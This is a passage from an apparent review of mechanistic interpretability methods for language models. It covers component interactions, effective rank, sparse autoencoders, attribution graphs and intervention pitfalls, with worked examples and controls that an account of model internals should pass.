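$$I(a,b) = f(r) - f(r-a) - f(r-b) + f(r-a-b) .$$

It measures how much the effect of removing $a$ depends on whether $b$ is present. If $f$ is linear, the interaction is zero.

Suppose a ReLU neuron with a threshold of 1 outputs ReLU(x − 1), and $a$ and $b$ each supply an input of 1. The neuron outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which is the whole output. Removing either contribution alone lowers the output by 1, so the effects measured this way sum to 2, although the total output is only 1.

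The formula also equals the loss from removing $a$, plus the loss from removing $b$, minus the loss from removing both. Its sign therefore distinguishes two situations that are otherwise confusing.

| Situation | Loss without $a$ | Loss without $b$ | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

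The last row describes backup heads, such as those in GPT-2 Small's name task.

Many current models have interactions built into their feed-forward neurons, whose activation is a product of two numbers. If $a$ alone supplies a first factor of 2 and $b$ alone supplies a second factor of 3, the activation is 6, all of it from the interaction. Feucht and colleagues found neurons of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B. When the model had to add hours, weekdays or months, one factor depended on the starting point and the other on the amount to add in about 17 of the 28 addition neurons. In one neuron, for example, the first factor responds to starting hours that are multiples of five, and the second responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five.

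A whole representation can show interactions too. *The Shape of Beliefs* tested whether the representation of a distribution is the sum of one shift for its mean and another for its spread. If it were, adding the two separately measured shifts would predict the representation for any combination of mean and spread, but the predicted vectors did not match the real ones.

Measuring interactions takes a lot of computation, because the 157 terms of BERT-base form 12,246 pairs and 632,710 groups of three. Normalisation makes almost every pair interact slightly, so an account needs a criterion for which interactions are large enough to matter.

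### Patterns across many inputs

Two components can look identical on each individual input and still do very different things. Consider two components that a model processing four tokens could have.

| Token | Representation so far | Component X adds | Component Y adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 4 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, 2) |

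X and Y both have a norm ratio of 0.71, a cosine of 0.71 and an importance score of 0.5 for every token. But X makes the four tokens differ from one another, while Y moves them all by the same amount.

Effective rank captures this difference. After subtracting the average representation, one finds the main directions of variation and the share $p_i$ of the total variance along each of them. Then

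$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big) .$$

The effective rank is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, 2 if two directions share the variance equally, and 1.38 if they split it 90% to 10%. In the table, X raises the effective rank from 1 to 2, but Y leaves it at 1.

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) applied this measure to the tokens of multiple-choice prompts in 14 models. The effective rank fell to a minimum partway through the network and then rose. In Pythia models, it was nearly constant across layers before training, so the minimum develops during training.

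Around this minimum, attention sublayers in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average (95% interval 1 to 11%), and feed-forward sublayers lowered it by 6.6% (95% interval 2 to 13%). The signs of both effects were the same in all six combinations of model and benchmark, but their sizes are uncertain.

This is the opposite of what one might expect from theory. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) recounts that earlier work proved that attention repeated on its own quickly makes all token representations alike, and described feed-forward sublayers as what prevents this. But the proof leaves out residual connections, which are normally enough to keep the representations distinct, and it doesn't determine what attention does at a particular depth of a trained model.

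Representational similarity analysis can test whether an attention head's outputs are more alike for prompts that share a chosen property. The method calculates the cosine between the head's outputs for every pair of prompts, then correlates these cosines with a table of which pairs share that property. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) used it to find heads that represent a relation such as "opposite of" in the same way whether the prompt is in English, in another language or in multiple-choice form.

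### Sparse features as the terms of the sum

The components of a Transformer need not be the best units for describing any of these relationships. As the line-breaking heads show, several components may build one feature, and a single component may also contribute to several. Sparse autoencoders, which learn directions from a model's representations, offer a different sum:

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon .$$

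Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, often called a feature, and $f_i$ is its activation. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce $x$ accurately, with a penalty for using many directions at once, so most activations are zero. The error $\varepsilon$ is the part of $x$ that the features don't reproduce, so the sum, unlike the split by component, is exact only if it includes this unexplained term.

Even a small error can matter. Suppose a representation is (3, 4, 0.5) and two features approximate it as (3, 3.8, 0). The error is (0, 0.2, 0.5), and its squared length is only about 1% of the representation's. But a later neuron with weights (0, 0, 4) gets its entire input of 2 from the error.

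An attribution graph connects features across layers. Each link gives the amount that one feature adds to the input of another, or to a logit, usually with attention weights and normalisation scales fixed at their values from the original run. The graph also needs nodes for reconstruction errors so that the amounts add up. In a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku predicting a line break, features for the current character count and for the width of earlier lines activate features for the space remaining on the line. These and features for the next word lead the model to predict a line break.

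Such a graph is good for discovering a mechanism, but it can split one simple quantity into many pieces. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the character count, each active over its own range, with about two active at a time. Together, the features reproduce the curve closely, apart from slight kinks. The researchers call this fragmentation a "complexity tax". Describing the curve itself avoids the fragmentation, but drawing the curve requires knowing in advance that the model counts characters.

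Features divide some quantities more neatly than others. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* found features in Gemma-2 models that respond to particular bracket depths. For the size of numbers, between 6 and 12 of the top 20 features responded selectively but erratically, and none rose or fell steadily as the number grew.

### Structure that the model does not use

All these methods search a very large space, so they can find patterns that have no role in the computation. For example, a linear classifier with 4,096 inputs can normally fit any labels, even random ones, for the 144 prompts in Engels and colleagues' month task. To avoid this, Engels and colleagues reduced the representations to five dimensions before fitting circles.

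Opiełka and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing heads by ranking heads once by representational similarity and once by activation patching. The patching score measured how much a head's normal output raised the probability of the right answer when the examples in the prompt were scrambled. In two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models, the two top-20 lists had at most four heads in common, and in the larger Llama model they had none.

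A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest causal effects, and a concept vector is the same sum for the heads chosen by similarity. To compare the two, Opiełka and colleagues added vectors from prompts about opposites to a model that was about to translate "salty" into French.

| Source of the vector | Function vector mainly raised | Concept vector mainly raised |
|---|---|---|
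| English prompts | "sweet", by 56 points | "sweet", by 49 points |
| French prompts | beginnings of French words, by up to 31 points | "sweet", by 54 points |
| Multiple-choice prompts | an opening bracket, by 53 points | "sweet", by 35 points |

The function vectors contain the format of the prompt as well as the relation. The concept vectors are more consistent across formats, although they usually have smaller effects when the formats match. So the structure found by similarity can influence the output, even if other heads have most of the effect in ordinary use.

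Removal tests in 17 models support this reading. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave the models abstract patterns to complete, such as AAABAAA, which continues with B. Removing the heads with the largest causal effects lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 points more than removing the same number of random heads. Removing heads chosen by similarity to the abstract pattern had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy by up to 20.7 points more than random removal.

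Other regular structure hardly mattered. Pinier and colleagues found heads in all 17 models that attend mainly to the symbol that occurs only once. Removing these heads did less damage on average than removing random ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, they removed 130 heads that attend to repeated symbols. The model's accuracy fell by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the abstract pattern from later heads with 100% accuracy.

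To find the month six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and later converts 14 into February, rather than moving around its circular representation of the months. Feucht and colleagues located the calculation in layer 18, but the circular representation of the answer did not appear at that position until layers 22 to 25. If the model had calculated by moving around the circle, that representation should have been present in layer 18.

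To confirm this, they copied the relevant part of the representation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from the question about August into the addition prompt, the model produced 14 or, oddly, 114. This is consistent with the earlier interventions on the circle, which changed the starting day or month, because the circle can represent the starting month even if the model does not use it to do the calculation.

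### When an intervention misleads

Changing a representation within a subspace and getting the expected answer also doesn't prove that the model normally uses that subspace. Suppose the first coordinate of a representation is 1 for one answer and −1 for the other, but no later component uses it. The second coordinate affects the output but is 0 on all real inputs. The model must therefore get its answer from something other than these two coordinates.

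Suppose we now copy the part along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) from an input with (1, 0) into one with (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1). This activates the second coordinate and changes the output, so the diagonal seems to contain the answer. But copying either coordinate alone would have no effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023. A method that searches for the most effective subspace may well select such a direction.

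In two recent studies, moving representations along a curve changed the model's behaviour smoothly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along the curves for cyclic concepts track distances between the resulting predictions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports similarly smooth changes for concepts such as colour and temperature. These results suggest that intermediate points on the curves have their own meaning.

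Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for weekdays and mostly found seven separate states. When they moved the representation around the circle at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions changed smoothly, as in the earlier work. At layer 2, the predictions changed in steps, with little change near each day and most of it between days. Layer 28 is so close to the output that a smooth movement there translates almost directly into smooth changes in the logits, regardless of what the points in between represent.

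They also looked for inputs that produce points between two days. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60° apart, but mentioning a time of day moved the representation by at most 6.3°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change outside the plane of the circle changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

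When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, however, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the representation mostly stayed in line with one of them. When the prompt made neither day more likely, the representation was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt made one day certain. Length was therefore informative about uncertainty when the researchers measured it within the right plane.

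The days of the week are separate categories, so a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently. Gupta and colleagues also caution that low sensitivity near a point may not reliably show that the model normally uses that point.

### Tests that an account should pass

The simplest safeguard is a control task, proposed by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, in which researchers train the same classifier on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on these, its success on the real labels is stronger evidence of what the classifier can learn than of what the model represents. For a circle of months, researchers could shuffle the order of the months and fit the circle again.

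Interventions need controls that change the representations by the same amount. When Eliasof kept only a quarter of the directions near the minimum in effective rank, the later structure relating the answer options to one another weakened, but random noise of the same size weakened it slightly more. Eliasof got better evidence from a more specific intervention, which copied the representations of a single replacement answer into the prompt. The model switched to that answer in about 10% of cases, and its preference for it rose reliably more than under the controls in 70 of 72 comparisons.

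A complicated measure should also predict more than a simple one. Eliasof used four summary numbers from detailed maps of how tokens vary together to predict the capability of models left out of the fit. These explained 68% of the variation, while four numbers based mainly on the plain effective rank explained 80%. The maps could still locate which answer option had changed, which a single rank cannot do. For the translation models, the obvious simple measure to compare against is each contribution's share of the next word's logit.

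A harder test is to predict the effects of interventions that were not used to build the account. Feucht and colleagues trained directions only on ordinary addition, then used them to change answers about months, weekdays and hours. For instance, changing the internal sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Such changes generally worked, but the researchers had to amplify them tenfold, which suggests that the directions are only part of the mechanism.

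They also transferred the internal sum from month questions that the model had answered incorrectly. In 63% of these interventions, the model produced the correct sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". This is strong evidence for the two-step account, because the model's original answers gave no sign that it had added correctly.

Engels and colleagues made a similar comparison between layers of Mistral 7B. A circle fitted directly at layer 8 worked well there but had almost no effect at layer 6. The circle from the sparse autoencoder was slightly weaker at layer 8 but still worked at layer 6, so it seems to describe something more stable. Gurnee and colleagues used their account to find character sequences that interfere with the counting heads and disrupt the model's line breaks.

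Finally, an account should hold across training runs that differ only in their random seed. Individual heads differ considerably between such runs, so it makes little sense to require the head with a given number to do the same job in each. Instead, one can check whether each run has a comparable subspace, an interaction of the same sign, or the same number of dimensions for a feature.

Much of the evidence comes from comparing different models. Engels and colleagues found circles in several models, but Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B and warn that the mechanism may not carry over. Several Pythia sizes now have ten runs each, which would allow a stricter test. Researchers could build the account on one run, then predict the effect of removing the corresponding subspace from the other nine. The removal is necessary because a pattern can recur in models that hardly depend on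 it, as the pattern of heads attending to unique symbols did in 17 models.
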